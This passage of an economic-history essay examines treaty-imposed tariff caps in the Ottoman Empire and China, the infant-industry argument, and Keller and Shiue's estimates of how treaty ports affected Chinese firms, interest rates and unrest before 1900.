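The mill closes under the low duty because it cannot match a price of 105, but it survives under the high duty. While it can make only 400 bolts, imports still set the price, and customers pay 25,000 more than before. Of this, the treasury gains 13,000 and the mill's owner 2,000. The other 10,000 pays for the extra labour and materials the mill uses to make cloth that was available for less abroad. Once the mill supplies everybody, the treasury collects no duty because there are no imports to tax.

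The mill is inefficient at this point, so the case for protecting it depends on its costs falling. If experience cuts them by 5 per cent a year, they drop below 100 after five years. But foreign mills were improving too. Imported cloth in the Ottoman Empire became a little over 2 per cent cheaper each year between 1800 and 1860, and if foreign prices keep falling at that rate, the mill needs eight years to catch up. If its costs fall by only 2 per cent a year, it never catches up and needs the tariff permanently.

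Even a mill that catches up may not have been worth protecting, since the later savings have to repay customers, with interest, for the higher prices they paid under protection. Its owner could also, in principle, have borrowed to cover eight years of losses. The case for public help is therefore strongest where banks will not lend for that long, or where rivals can hire away the workers the first mill has trained, which leaves owners with no reason to pay for training.

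The tariff caps did not rule out a subsidy, which would keep the mill open without raising the price of cloth. With the duty still at 5 per cent, the mill would need a subsidy of 20 a bolt to sell at 105. The treasury would pay out 8,000 for 400 bolts and collect only 3,000 in duty on the imported bolts, whereas the 30 per cent tariff would bring in 18,000. Economists generally prefer the subsidy, but the Ottoman and Chinese governments were so short of money that they could hardly afford one on any scale. The treaties had capped tariffs, the form of protection that raised revenue, at least at first.

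### What the treasury lost

Customs supplied 15 per cent of Ottoman revenue in 1877 and 16 per cent in 1911, according to *1330 tarihli Rusumat Salnamesi’ne göre Osmanlı gümrükleri*, a thesis on the empire's customs. A rough calculation shows how much more the state might have raised if it had controlled its tariffs. Pamuk and Williamson put imports in 1913 at £39.4 million. An 11 per cent duty on that sum comes to about £4.3 million, or 4.8 million liras. That is 17 per cent of the 28 million liras of revenue the state expected in 1914, which is close to the thesis's figures. If a 30 per cent duty had cut imports by a third, it would still have brought in £7.9 million. The gain is nearly 4 million liras, or about 14 per cent of all state revenue. Smuggling or a larger fall in imports would reduce it.

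Some of the empire's creditors also wanted higher duties. Adam Block, who represented British and Belgian bondholders on the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, complained that the treaties left the state short of money for reform and held back industry. He had an interest in higher duties, because the administration took control of the extra revenue from 1907. His complaint is still telling, because he was British and British exporters benefited from the low duties.

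Birdal points out two further losses. The Ottomans had already agreed to low duties, so they had no tariff concession to offer in return for lower French and Italian tariffs on their wine. The treaties also barred state monopolies except in salt and tobacco, although many European treasuries drew a good income from monopolies in matches, alcohol or playing cards. That ban may have helped industry, because the foreign-owned tobacco monopoly drove cigarette makers out of the empire. Some of them moved to Egypt, where they later became central to local industry.

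### French cotton under the blockade

The infant-industry argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect, and they may choose those that would have succeeded anyway. The economist Réka Juhász studied a case in which the protection was accidental. Napoleon tried to shut British goods out of the Continent, but smugglers brought them in by roundabout routes. Yarn for northern France, which used to cross the Channel, now came through Germany or up from the Mediterranean, while routes to the south changed much less. The longer routes gave northern spinners strong protection, even though Napoleon disliked their industry because it depended on imported cotton.

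Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used shipping reports to work out each French department's cheapest route to London before and during the Napoleonic Wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land. On this measure, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She compared the number of mechanical cotton spindles in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. The total across the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, and it grew most where the route had lengthened most. The predicted difference in growth between a department at the 25th percentile of route lengthening and one at the 75th is about as large as the average department's spindle capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which competed less with British goods, show no such pattern.

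The departments that gained from protection kept their advantage. For each extra spindle that protection had brought a department by 1812, it had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Industrial value added per head was also higher in these departments in 1860, though not later. The working paper also reports higher labour productivity there, but the abstract of the published article, Juhász (2018), does not mention this result.

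This is the best evidence that temporary protection can create a lasting industry, but it is hard to apply to Aleppo or Shanghai. France kept its barriers against British cotton after 1815, so the later figures mostly show which French regions did best inside a protected market, though growth in French cotton exports suggests that some firms could compete abroad. The regional comparison also cannot measure the gain for France as a whole, because some northern mills may have replaced southern ones, and spinning did shrink in departments near the Spanish border.

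France also started from a better position. Its cotton industry was about as large as Britain's in the mid-eighteenth century, and the state had spent years on industrial spies, foreign mechanics and subsidies. Yet in 1790, before the blockade, France had only 900 spinning jennies, against 18,000 in Britain. The blockade finally worked, but it gave French spinners very high protection. In the northern department of Eure, a common machine-spun yarn sold for two to three times its pre-blockade London price, and British yarn generally cost even more. Expensive raw cotton explains part of the French price, but the barrier to British yarn was still far higher than a 30 per cent duty.

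### Tariffs and growth before 1914

Comparisons between countries once seemed to favour tariffs too. The economic historian Paul Bairoch argued in 1972 that continental Europe grew faster after it returned to protection in the late nineteenth century than it had under freer trade. Kevin O'Rourke found in 2000 that, among ten countries between 1875 and 1914, higher tariffs went with faster growth. Douglas Irwin objected that countries such as Canada and Argentina had high duties mainly to raise revenue, and grew quickly because they had good land and foreign capital. Sibylle Lehmann and O'Rourke answered part of this objection in 2011, when they separated the types of duty and found that those on industrial goods went with faster growth but those meant for revenue did not. The same year, Moritz Schularick and Solomos Solomou used other methods and found no reliable link between tariffs and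 growth.

These studies provide little evidence about the Ottoman Empire or China. O'Rourke's ten countries were all richer than either, and most already had the engineers, banks and schools that a protected mill needs. Japan, which was poorer than those ten, built a cotton-spinning industry while treaties still limited its duties to about 5 per cent.

Research on single countries gives better evidence of cause and effect. Richard Harris, Ian Keay and Frank Lewis studied the Canadian tariff of 1879, which raised duties much more for some industries than for others. They found that output and productivity then grew faster in the industries with more protection.

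The newest American work suggests the opposite. In *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, Klein and Meissner (2024) study the United States between 1870 and 1909, when its tariffs averaged 35 per cent. They use the same arithmetic that eroded the Chinese tariff. When a duty is a fixed sum, a fall in the world price raises it as a percentage of that price, without any change by Congress. According to their slides from January 2025, they combine such price shocks with each industry's exposure to fixed-sum duties. AEI's *Again, Tariffs Didn’t Make American Manufacturing Great* reports that their data match the duties on 8,300 products with manufacturing records for each state.

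"Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great? New Evidence from the Gilded Age" finds that higher tariffs reduced output per worker in most industries, probably because they weakened foreign competition and let smaller, less productive firms enter. It concludes that the tariffs are unlikely to have made American manufacturing competitive. A Cato Institute research brief with the same title reports that the tariffs increased output, employment and the number of firms on average, which matters more for the Ottoman case. Textiles were among the industries that grew, while industries with concentrated ownership, such as tobacco, tended to shrink.

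Weak newcomers lower average efficiency in a country that already has good mills, but a country with almost none uses tariffs to attract newcomers. The American findings therefore count against the claim that tariffs make firms efficient, while supporting the simpler claim that a 30 per cent duty would have produced more Ottoman mills. They do not settle whether those mills would ever have made up for the higher prices their customers paid.

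den Besten and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs*, look at the whole American economy over a longer period and find that tariff increases cut imports sharply, then exports, and left output and manufacturing persistently lower. Part of the damage may come from retaliation, which the Ottoman Empire had less reason to fear, since it mostly sold raw materials that European factories wanted.

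### The state factories

Both Egypt and the Ottoman government tried to build industry without relying on a tariff. Mohammed Ali began building factories in Egypt in the late 1810s, and by the 1830s his textile mills employed perhaps 30,000 people. He bought cotton from peasants at prices he set himself, sold much of the cloth to his own army and kept competitors out. Even so, the mills did badly. Most ran on animal power, the machines wore out quickly in the dust, and some mills were idle or closed by the late 1830s.

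The convention of 1838 took effect in Egypt only after the European powers defeated Mohammed Ali in 1840. The settlement that followed also limited his army to 18,000 men, so the mills lost their monopolies and their main customer, the army, at about the same time. The historian Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid Marsot blamed British pressure for the mills' collapse. But the closures of the 1830s, before the convention took effect, support Owen's view that such factories would have failed anyway, though they do not prove it for every mill.

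The largest Ottoman industrial programme came after the convention, in the 1840s. The government built ironworks and cloth mills west of Istanbul and a woollen mill at Izmit, with European machines and foremen, largely to supply the army and the palace. A guaranteed buyer is worth more to a factory than a 30 per cent duty, yet most of these works had closed or run down by the end of the 1850s. The fez factory in Istanbul and the silk works at Hereke were among the few that lasted. Even this protection evidently could not make up for expensive fuel, imported skills and official management. Private owners might have managed better, but hardly any were willing to invest in large mills at the time.

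### China after 1929

China's first national tariff in more than eighty years took effect in February 1929, with rates from 7.5 to 27.5 per cent. Japan was the last important power to agree, in 1930, and it secured a delay of up to three years in the increases on many of its goods. The average duty rose from about 4 per cent of the value of imports before 1929 to more than 25 per cent by the mid-1930s.

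Regaining control of tariffs was a clear success for China's treasury. By 1936 tariffs brought in 43.7 per cent of the central government's tax revenue, although foreign trade was only 3.6 per cent of national output. The Nationalist government needed the money for its debts and army, and much of it came from duties on sugar, kerosene and other goods that ordinary people bought. The government also taxed imported fertilizer, which did not help farmers.

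High duties made smuggling more profitable. In the mill example, smuggling a bolt past customs saves 5 under the low duty and 30 under the high one. Thai's *Law, State-Building, and the War on Smuggling in Coastal China, 1927-1937* describes how smuggling became rampant after China recovered control of its tariff, threatening revenue and public order. The government passed new laws and greatly expanded enforcement. Because of smuggling, the tariff protected industry less than the published rates suggest, particularly along the coast, where most factories stood.

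The 1929 tariff's effect on industry is harder to see. Chinese factory output had been growing quickly since the 1910s, and the standard index, by the economist John K. Chang, shows no obvious jump in 1929. China began exporting more cotton yarn than it imported in about 1927, while the old tariff was still in force, so spinning, the classic infant industry, had grown without high duties. The new tariff also protected Japanese-owned mills in Shanghai as much as their Chinese rivals, because foreigners had been free to run factories in the treaty ports since 1895. In 1931 the government offset part of the benefit with a new excise on factory yarn.

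Currency movements also obscure the tariff's effect. China used silver money, and the price of silver fell steeply between 1929 and 1931. This made foreign goods more expensive in China and protected its factories just as the tariff began to do the same. Later in 1931 Britain and Japan let their currencies fall, and from 1934 American purchases raised the price of silver, so imports became cheaper and Chinese prices dropped. Meanwhile, Shanghai's mills lost an important market when Japan seized Manchuria. Factories did well from 1929 to 1931 and struggled in the mid-1930s, even though the tariff was much higher by then. This timing suggests that silver and the loss of markets mattered more than the tariff.

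### Turkey after 1929

Turkey's tariffs rose more sharply. In a later essay on Turkey during the Depression, Pamuk puts the average tariff at about 13 per cent before October 1929, 46 per cent after it, and more than 60 per cent by the second half of the 1930s. Imports fell from about 15 per cent of national output at the end of the 1920s to about 7 per cent ten years later. Manufacturing grew quickly while much of the world was in a slump.

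The dates do not fit well with the common view that state factories drove industrial growth. The government's first five-year industrial plan began in 1934, and the big state cotton mill at Kayseri opened in 1935. Pamuk argues that state enterprises added only modestly to growth until the end of the decade, and that most of the early increase came from small and medium-sized private firms taking over the market that imports had left. The growth of these private firms is the strongest evidence that the old cap had kept out manufacturers who could have survived behind a higher tariff.

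Even then, the tariff was only one of the things reducing imports. Importers knew when it would change and stocked up in 1929, so their purchases would have fallen in 1930 whatever the duty. As export earnings collapsed, the government brought in exchange controls, and in November 1931 it set quotas on imports. A quota limits imports however cheap they are, so after the first two years it is impossible to tell how much protection the tariff was still adding.

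The Depression also reversed the price movement that had drawn workers out of Ottoman workshops a century earlier. Wheat prices fell by more than half within a few years, and in the model Pamuk and Williamson use, cheaper food would have moved some labour back into manufacturing even without a tariff. Farmers, who made up most of Turkey's population, had to buy the protected cloth and sugar with what they earned from the cheaper wheat.

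## What did the treaty ports do to China's economy before 1900?

China's tariff cap applied to the whole country, but much of the treaty system operated only in particular cities. By the end of the nineteenth century, about 30 prefectures (districts made up of several counties) had a treaty port, a consulate or a customs station, according to Keller and Shiue. These were slightly under a tenth of all prefectures.

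### The fly on the elephant

Historians long thought that so few ports could not have changed much. In 1970 Rhoads Murphey, an American historian of Asian cities, compared the foreigners in Shanghai to a fly on an elephant. He concluded that the fly could provoke a violent reaction but not "change the elephant's basic nature" (quoted in Bickers 2016, *Fly on an elephant's back*).

Murphey thought that Chinese commerce was already too efficient for foreigners to displace. Chinese merchants moved goods cheaply by river and canal and had their own guilds and credit, so foreign firms mostly stayed in the ports and sold through them. Early British experience supports him. In 1852 W. H. Mitchell, a magistrate in Hong Kong, reported that China was buying so little British cloth because farm families wove their own in the slack months, and their cloth lasted longer.

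Part of Murphey's case no longer holds. In a 1977 book he wrote that the official figures probably overstated China's foreign trade by close to 100 per cent because they counted goods twice. Keller and Shiue reply that the customs service recorded re-exports separately, so historians can count a bale once even if it landed at Shanghai and went on to Tianjin. Better trade figures still cannot show whether the ports changed anything inland. Keller and Shiue try to measure that directly in their study of the consequences of the Opium War.

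### Comparing prefectures before and after

The results below come from the February 2023 version of that study. Shiue's own list of papers, *Current research*, includes an April 2024 redraft subtitled *Spatial Dimensions*, but no journal version.

Keller and Shiue follow up to 313 prefectures year by year from 1821 to 1899. For example, Wuhu, a river port in Anhui province, got its first consulate in 1877. Their method takes the change in Wuhu after 1877 and subtracts the change over the same years in Anhui prefectures without foreigners. Comparing Wuhu with its own past removes the effect of fixed advantages such as its position on the Yangtze, and subtracting the change in the other prefectures removes the effect of any flood or rebellion that hit all of Anhui equally.

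Foreigners do not seem to have put treaty ports in places that were already booming. Between 1776 and 1820, population grew by about 23 per cent in the prefectures that later had treaty ports and by 29 per cent in the others.

Keller and Shiue also find no difference in industrial trends before the first ports opened. But because no prefecture had a modern firm or a steam engine before 1842, this check cannot show which places would have industrialized first once steam power reached East Asia. A river port near the silk districts was a likely candidate whether or not it became a treaty port.

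### What "13 per cent more firms" means

Keller and Shiue's main industrial result is a coefficient of 0.133, which they interpret as 13 per cent more Chinese-owned industrial firms in prefectures with a port or consulate. That figure should be read cautiously because such firms were rare. In 1899 there were 356 of them in 65 prefectures, and the other four-fifths of prefectures had none. Shanghai's prefecture had 92 and Canton's had 71, so the remaining 63 averaged about three each.

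Keller and Shiue add one to each prefecture's number of firms before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. A coefficient of 0.133 therefore means that the number of firms plus one is about 14 per cent higher.

| Firms without a port or consulate | Firms with one | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | undefined |
| 1 | 1.28 | 28% |
| 10 | 11.6 | 16% |
| 90 | 103 | 14% |

The stated 13 per cent is roughly right only for a place like Shanghai. For prefectures that would otherwise have had no firms, the estimate amounts to one extra firm for every seven prefectures.

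Keller and Shiue also run the comparison with a method that handles zeros directly, which gives a coefficient of 2.144, or about eight and a half times as many firms. The two results are compatible if the average prefecture would otherwise have had about one-fiftieth of a firm, since eight and a half times that is still only about a sixth of a firm. The ports thus greatly increased a very small number of firms, and the effect was tiny relative to the size of China.

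The result does not depend on Shanghai, because the coefficient is still 0.124 without it. Leaving out observations with Russian or Japanese consulates lowers it to 0.088. The paper also finds more machinery and steam engines near the foreigners, though by 1899 only 26 prefectures had any industrial machinery and 13 had a steam engine.

The word "industrial" is also used loosely, since the count includes trading and shipping companies. About a third of the firms reeled silk, and others mined coal or drilled for oil. Factories spread more widely only after 1895.

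### Foreign firms and export markets

Keller and Shiue think Chinese businessmen learned from the foreign companies around them. The number of foreign firms in the ports rose from 440 in 1882 to 933 in 1899. When the analysis accounts for how many foreign firms and banks each prefecture had, the effect of the port itself disappears.

Tang Tingshu's career shows how this learning could happen. He worked for the British trading house Jardine Matheson as a comprador, a Chinese manager who dealt with local customers and suppliers. In 1873 he left to run the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which competed with foreign shipping lines, and he later opened a large coal mine. *Awakening Latent Human Capital* (2025) points out that the ports offered educated Chinese new careers in business. Still, foreign firms went where they expected good business, and Chinese firms presumably did the same,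 so some of the association may arise because both judged the same places worth investing in.

Access to foreign customers seems to have mattered too. Chinese firms were more numerous around customs stations that handled a larger share of the country's exports. Import shares made no difference once the analysis included exports. The link with exports is plausible, since steam-reeled silk went mainly to foreign buyers. But the export shares date from 1882, when some of these firms were already operating, so the firms may partly explain the exports.

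After its defeats in the Opium Wars, the Qing government also built industry itself, starting 36 "self-strengthening" projects, mostly arsenals and shipyards, in 21 prefectures. Private Chinese firms were much more common near these projects, but controlling for the projects hardly changes the estimated effect of the ports. Keller and Shiue count the projects as a Chinese response to Western pressure. The projects are also evidence that the state could bring in foreign machinery on its own initiative, without a foreign settlement nearby.

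### Interest rates from the price of rice

Comparable records of interest rates across nineteenth-century China do not exist, so Keller and Shiue infer the rates from grain prices, which Qing officials reported every month from every prefecture.

Grain is cheapest just after the harvest and gets more expensive until the next one. Suppose a merchant can buy rice for 100 taels in October or lend the same money at 1 per cent a month. He will store the rice only if he expects to sell it in April for at least 106 taels, plus the costs of storage and spoilage. If lending earns only half a per cent a month, 103 taels plus those costs is enough. A steeper rise in price between harvests therefore suggests that credit is more expensive.

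By this measure, a treaty port or consulate lowered interest rates by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 7.4 per cent. A merchant who borrowed 1,000 taels for a year would have saved about 24 taels in interest.

The appendix describes the 7.4 per cent as the full cost of carrying grain, so it includes spoilage as well as interest. The analysis compares places with similar weather to allow for differences in spoilage, but it does not subtract spoilage from the average. The grain figures also reflect the cost of money to well-established merchants. Villagers would have paid more, since pawnshops commonly charged 2 or 3 per cent a month. The figures are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, larger than the average, so they are useful only when many are averaged.

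Steamships could also explain the result. Wuhu became a major rice market after it opened, and steamers carried its rice south to Canton. If cheap rice arrives in Canton every spring, the spring price there will rise less, whatever merchants pay for credit. The main analysis does not control for grain shipments, so some of the 2.4 points may reflect better transport.

### Consular courts and credit

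Keller and Shiue attribute much of the fall in interest rates to law. When they analyse consulates alone, they find that consulates lowered rates by 3.1 points, compared with only 1.9 for treaty ports. Lower risk is a likelier explanation than foreign money, because once the analysis allows for consulates, rates were higher where there were more foreign banks. The greater effect of consulates also counts against steamships as the whole explanation.

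Foreign lenders cared about legal security. Jardine lent to Chinese merchants against shares and property deeds, which it could hope to seize if the borrower did not pay. But the defendant's nationality generally decided the court, so a British lender who sued a Chinese borrower had to bring the case before a Chinese official. Some countries had their consul settle such cases jointly with the official. Britain after 1876 and the United States after 1880 routinely sent an assessor, who could question witnesses and object to the proceedings. Foreign creditors therefore had the support of diplomatic pressure in a Chinese court more often than they had access to a court of their own.

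Keller and Shiue test the legal explanation further by identifying the countries that used their privileges most fully. These countries tried all kinds of cases in China, heard appeals there, ran their own prisons and sent assessors. Within 150 kilometres of these countries' consulates, interest rates were 2.8 percentage points lower than in unaffected regions, and the fuller use of legal powers accounted for almost half of the difference.

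Only Britain and the United States met all four conditions, and only after they began sending assessors, so in practice the measure identifies British and American consulates from the late 1870s onwards. In those years China was also recovering from the mid-century rebellions, steamship traffic was growing, and British merchants were the largest group of foreign traders. The test result is consistent with the legal explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the law from these other factors.

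Consular law also had no obvious benefit for two Chinese merchants who lived far inland and dealt only with each other, since no foreign court or assessor had any say in their disputes. Keller and Shiue suggest that people travelled to the ports for loans, and that safer dealing and new financial methods spread outward from there. They may well be right, but they have no loan contracts from the interior to confirm it.

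### How far inland?

Distance matters most for Murphey's argument, because he was right if the ports affected only themselves. Keller and Shiue draw rings around each prefecture and test whether a port or consulate in each ring affected the prefecture's interest rate.

| Location of the foreign presence | Effect of a treaty port (points) | Effect of a consulate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In the prefecture itself | −3.2 (port or consulate) | |
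| Up to 150 km away | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| 150–300 km | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 300–450 km | −0.8 | no clear effect |
| 450–600 km | no clear effect | no clear effect |

They calculate that the ports had a significant effect on 87 per cent of the prefectures with grain records, with most of the exceptions in the north-west. The figure is a projection, because it assigns each prefecture the average effect at its distance from a port. But ports do seem to have affected interest rates 200 or 300 kilometres away, which Murphey's theory cannot easily explain.

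The evidence that the treaty ports affected industry is much weaker. A port up to 150 kilometres away had no detectable effect on the number of Chinese industrial firms. The estimated effect of a port 150 to 300 kilometres away was positive but fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If know-how spread outward from the ports, nearer places should have gained first. Keller and Shiue attribute this odd pattern to the very small number of firms. Before 1900, China may have had slightly cheaper credit, but it had hardly any new factories.

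### Did China as a whole gain?

Credit in China became more expensive over the century. The average interest rate in Keller and Shiue's data rose from about 6 per cent in the early years to about 9.5 per cent in the last two decades. Prefectures with consulates ended the century about 2 points below the others, at roughly 7.5 per cent, but the same prefectures had averaged 6.4 per cent before 1842. Merchants near the consulates were therefore probably paying more than their predecessors had, though less than merchants elsewhere.

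Keller and Shiue argue that foreigners did not cause the national rise in rates, because rates would then have risen most where foreigners were. That follows if the damage was local, but not if it reached the whole country through the central government, such as through a loss of authority after a military defeat.

Comparing prefectures can even make harm look like a benefit. If opening the coast leaves interest rates there unchanged but raises them inland by 2 percentage points, the comparison will suggest that the ports lowered rates by 2 points. Something like this may have happened in northern China. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz has shown that the late Qing government moved money and attention towards the coast and neglected the Grand Canal and the Yellow River dykes, which badly hurt the inland districts that depended on them. In Keller and Shiue's maps, interest rates are lowest in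 the northern interior in the first half of the century and on the southern coast in the second.

They look for such transfers and find none, because rates did not rise in the rings around the ports. But the rings extend only 600 kilometres. When Shanghai opened, it took trade from Canton, about 1,200 kilometres away, and thousands of porters and boatmen in the south lost their work.

Historians also disagree about when Shanghai replaced Suzhou as the commercial capital of the Yangtze delta. Most scholars date the change to the opening of Shanghai and the Taiping Rebellion, but Marmé (2017), in *From Suzhou to Shanghai*, argues that it came far later. If he is right, the old inland network still handled much of the trade during the decades that Keller and Shiue study.

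### Revenue and unrest

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service brought the clearest gain to the state. Shanghai's customs revenue tripled in the first year after the Yangtze opened to foreign trade, according to *William Nelson Lovatt in Late Qing China* (2023). Nationally, the service collected about 5 million taels in 1861 and more than 20 million a year by the early 1890s, partly because it took over an inland tax on opium in 1887. This money helped to pay for the government's industrial programme, including the Jiangnan Arsenal at Shanghai and the navy yard at Fuzhou.

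The service's staff also built lighthouses, dredged harbours and started a modern postal service, work that no Chinese agency had done on the same scale. Chinese and foreign shipowners both benefited, and Chinese taxpayers paid for the work through the duties. A Chinese-run service with the same rules might have done as well, but the Qing court had not managed to create one before 1854.

Keller and Shiue argue that the foreign presence also weakened the state by encouraging unrest. They used a computer program to search the Veritable Records of the Qing Dynasty, a court chronicle of more than a thousand volumes, and found about 24,000 reports of protest between 1821 and 1899. The program separated armed uprisings over rents, taxes and food from the activities of secret societies, which included sects, brotherhoods and bandit gangs. The dynasty regarded these societies as enemies.

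The evidence for the argument comes from the area around the ports and consulates. Prefectures within 150 kilometres of one had about 50 per cent more secret-society incidents (a coefficient of 0.411 with a standard error of 0.124). The average prefecture had one incident every six years, so the increase amounts to roughly one more every twelve years. In the basic comparison, prefectures with a port or consulate also had more incidents, but the difference is too small to rule out chance (a coefficient of 0.194 with a standard error of 0.163).

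The location of the unrest makes sense because foreign troops and police kept order in the ports, while the British navy drove pirates off the southern coast and up the rivers, where some joined bandit gangs. But the data have problems. Keller, Shiue and Yan (2024), in *Mining Chinese Historical Sources At Scale*, find that a computer is no worse than human researchers at identifying unrest. Sorting the incidents by type is harder, and the program used for the Opium War study misclassified about one in five. Officials near the ports may also have reported more incidents because trouble there could bring in a foreign power.

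Even if the estimate is right, an extra incident every twelve years is a small part of China's disorder in these decades. The Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. It began in the south, where the loss of Canton's trade had left many men without work, and some of the displaced pirates fought for the rebels for a time. Population pressure, famine and official corruption would have made the region dangerous anyway. Comparing prefectures cannot show whether opening the ports made the rebellion more likely, but if it did so even slightly, the expected harm was far greater than any gain from cheaper credit.

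### Spinners and weavers

Cotton yarn was the imported product that reached most households. Imports grew from a few thousand tonnes a year in the early 1870s to about 165,000 tonnes in 1899, much of it coarse yarn from Bombay mills. Cloth sold less well, for the reasons Mitchell had given.

Spinning suffered more than weaving because machines had improved it far more. A mill worker could produce dozens of times as much yarn as a woman with a wheel, while a power loom had a much smaller advantage over a handloom. The historian Albert Feuerwerker estimated that China's output of hand-spun yarn fell by about half between the 1870s and the first decade of the twentieth century. Over the same period, the output of handwoven cloth rose slightly, and hand-weavers still supplied about three-quarters of the cotton cloth people used.

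The two trends were connected, as they were in the Ottoman Empire. In the Yangtze delta, a family took about seven days to make a bolt of cloth, with four spent on spinning and one on weaving. A family that bought its yarn could weave several bolts in the time it had needed for one. Machine yarn was also strong enough for the long threads of the warp, so many weavers combined it with their own hand-spun thread. In provinces that grew little cotton, such as Yunnan and Guizhou, imported yarn let families weave cloth they had previously bought from elsewhere.

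Whether a household gained depended on what it could do with the time it had spent spinning. Spinning often paid less than it cost to feed the spinner, and women, children and old people did it because they had no better-paid work. A family with a loom and a market nearby could weave cloth instead, but a widow who owned only a spinning wheel lost her income. China had tens of millions of spinning households, and nobody recorded how many were in each position, so the net effect on their incomes is unknown. Buyers of cloth gained from lower prices.

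The treaties helped foreign yarn, though they were not the main reason for its success. Importers could pay a single extra charge of half the import duty and then send their goods inland free of the likin, a tax on internal trade that the government had introduced in 1853 to fund its war against the Taiping rebels. Chinese cloth and yarn had no such general exemption. As with the Ottoman internal duty, the government itself caused part of this disadvantage. An import duty of 5 per cent, or even 30 per cent, could hardly have saved hand spinning, which needed dozens of times as much labour as machine spinning.

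### Trade between the ports

The ports also traded with one another, often more than with foreigners. In 1904 Shanghai sent about as many goods to Chefoo, a single port in Shandong, as it sent to Great Britain. *Trade in China During the Treaty-Port Era* (Keller, Andres Santiago and Shiue, 2016) uses that year's customs records to estimate how much improvements in one port benefited fourteen others.

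In Keller and colleagues' model, every port can make every kind of good, and buyers choose the cheapest supplier after adding the cost of transport. The gains from trade depend on how different the ports are. Hankow and Ningbo both gain a lot by specializing if Hankow is much better at pressing oil and Ningbo much better at weaving, but they gain little if each does both jobs about equally well. Judging by the prices of 26 goods, the Chinese ports were much more alike than rich countries were in 1990. They conclude that better transport within China could bring only limited gains.

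In another calculation, a 20 per cent improvement in Shanghai's technology raises real income there by 1.47 per cent, and by an average of 0.23 per cent across all fifteen ports. Nearby Ningbo gains 0.5 per cent, while distant Tianjin loses slightly because Shanghai's goods displace some of Tianjin's own.

These gains look tiny because the 20 per cent improvement applies to a technical parameter, *T*, and not to output per worker. In this type of model, average productivity rises with *T* raised to the power 1/θ, where θ measures how alike the ports are. Keller and colleagues estimate θ at 18.7, and 1.2 to the power 1/18.7 is about 1.01, so they have calculated the effect of a 1 per cent rise in Shanghai's productivity, although they describe it as 20 per cent in their summary. A true 20 per cent rise would require *T* to grow about thirtyfold, and the gains would be many times larger.

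The correction removes one reason for thinking the benefits were small, but the other reason remains, which is that the ports had similar strengths. The model's results for cheaper transport are harder to trust. When Keller and colleagues halve trade barriers in the model, Ningbo loses 31 per cent of its income and Shanghai 17 per cent, because customers find suppliers closer to home. The simple average for the fifteen ports is a loss of about 1 per cent, which is strange because the change makes it cheaper to move goods everywhere.

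Keller and colleagues find that barriers to trade between the ports were three to nine times as high in 1879 as in 1904, though they do not claim to measure what the opening of the ports caused. Steamships probably explain much of the fall in these barriers. The treaties had given foreign ships the right to carry goods along China's coast and up the Yangtze, but Tang Tingshu's company had been running Chinese steamers on the same routes since the 1870s.

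## Did treaty-port industry spread and last after 1895?

Before 1895 the treaties let foreigners trade in Chinese ports but gave them no clear right to manufacture there, though some opened silk-reeling works and other plants anyway. After defeating China in war, Japan imposed a peace treaty at Shimonoseki in April 1895 that let Japanese subjects run "all kinds of manufacturing industries" in the open ports and import machinery at the ordinary duty (*Treaty Between Japan and China*). Most-favoured-nation clauses gave the other powers the same rights.

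The clause also gave goods made in China by Japanese owners the same exemptions from inland taxes as imports. Chinese-owned mills had no treaty right to these exemptions.

Chinese factory owners may still have gained from the clause. Local guilds and officials had often blocked modern factories, even ones that Chinese owners had registered under foreign names. Debin Ma (2008) argues in *Economic growth in the Lower Yangzi region of China in 1911–1937* that the treaty indirectly legitimized Chinese factories too. The number of new Chinese factories rose, according to counts in *Industrialization in China* (Brandt, Ma and Rawski, 2016).

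| Years | Chinese private factories founded | Share on the south-east coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 42 | 88% |
| 1891–1900 | 99 | 70% |
| 1901–10 | 437 | 46% |
| 1911–15 (five years only) | 438 | 48% |

More than half of the factories founded after 1900 were outside the coastal belt from Jiangsu to Guangdong, but that belt still produced 66 per cent of China's industrial output in 1933. The south-west had 8 per cent of the factories founded before 1911 but produced less than 1 per cent of output in 1933, so its factories must have been small or short-lived.

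The factory clause explains only part of the increase, because the defeat also frightened the Qing government into reform. The government introduced limited liability for companies, replaced the old civil service examinations with modern schooling and dropped much of its resistance to railways. China had 364 kilometres of track in 1894 and more than 21,000 by 1937.

### Fast growth from a tiny base

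John K. Chang's index shows factory and mining output growing by about 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1936, a tenfold increase. This is too high for industry as a whole, because the index covers only 15 products, ten of them minerals and metals, and mining grew unusually fast, especially in Manchuria after Japan seized it in 1931. Chang calculated that between 1926 and 1936 output grew by 14 per cent a year in Manchuria and 6.4 per cent in the rest of China. The historian Toru Kubo later added silk and flour and revised the cotton figures, which lowered the national rate to about 8 per cent and the total increase to six- or sevenfold.

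Ma sets both indices beside figures for Shanghai and Japan. The rates below are percentages per year.

| | China (Chang) | China (Kubo) | Shanghai | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895–1912 | – | – | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| 1912–25 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| 1925–36 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

Ma concludes that Shanghai grew faster than Japan from 1912 to 1936, at 9.6 per cent a year against 8.3. The Japanese figure must be a mistake, since it is lower than the rate for either half of the period. The rates for the two halves imply about 9 per cent for Japan, which leaves Shanghai only slightly ahead, and Japan grew faster than Shanghai after 1925.

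Chinese owners ran most of this industry. Outside Manchuria, their firms produced 78 per cent of factory output and employed 83 per cent of factory workers in 1933, according to Brandt and colleagues. These shares imply that foreign firms produced over a third more per worker than Chinese firms. With Manchuria included, the Chinese share of output was about 70 per cent.

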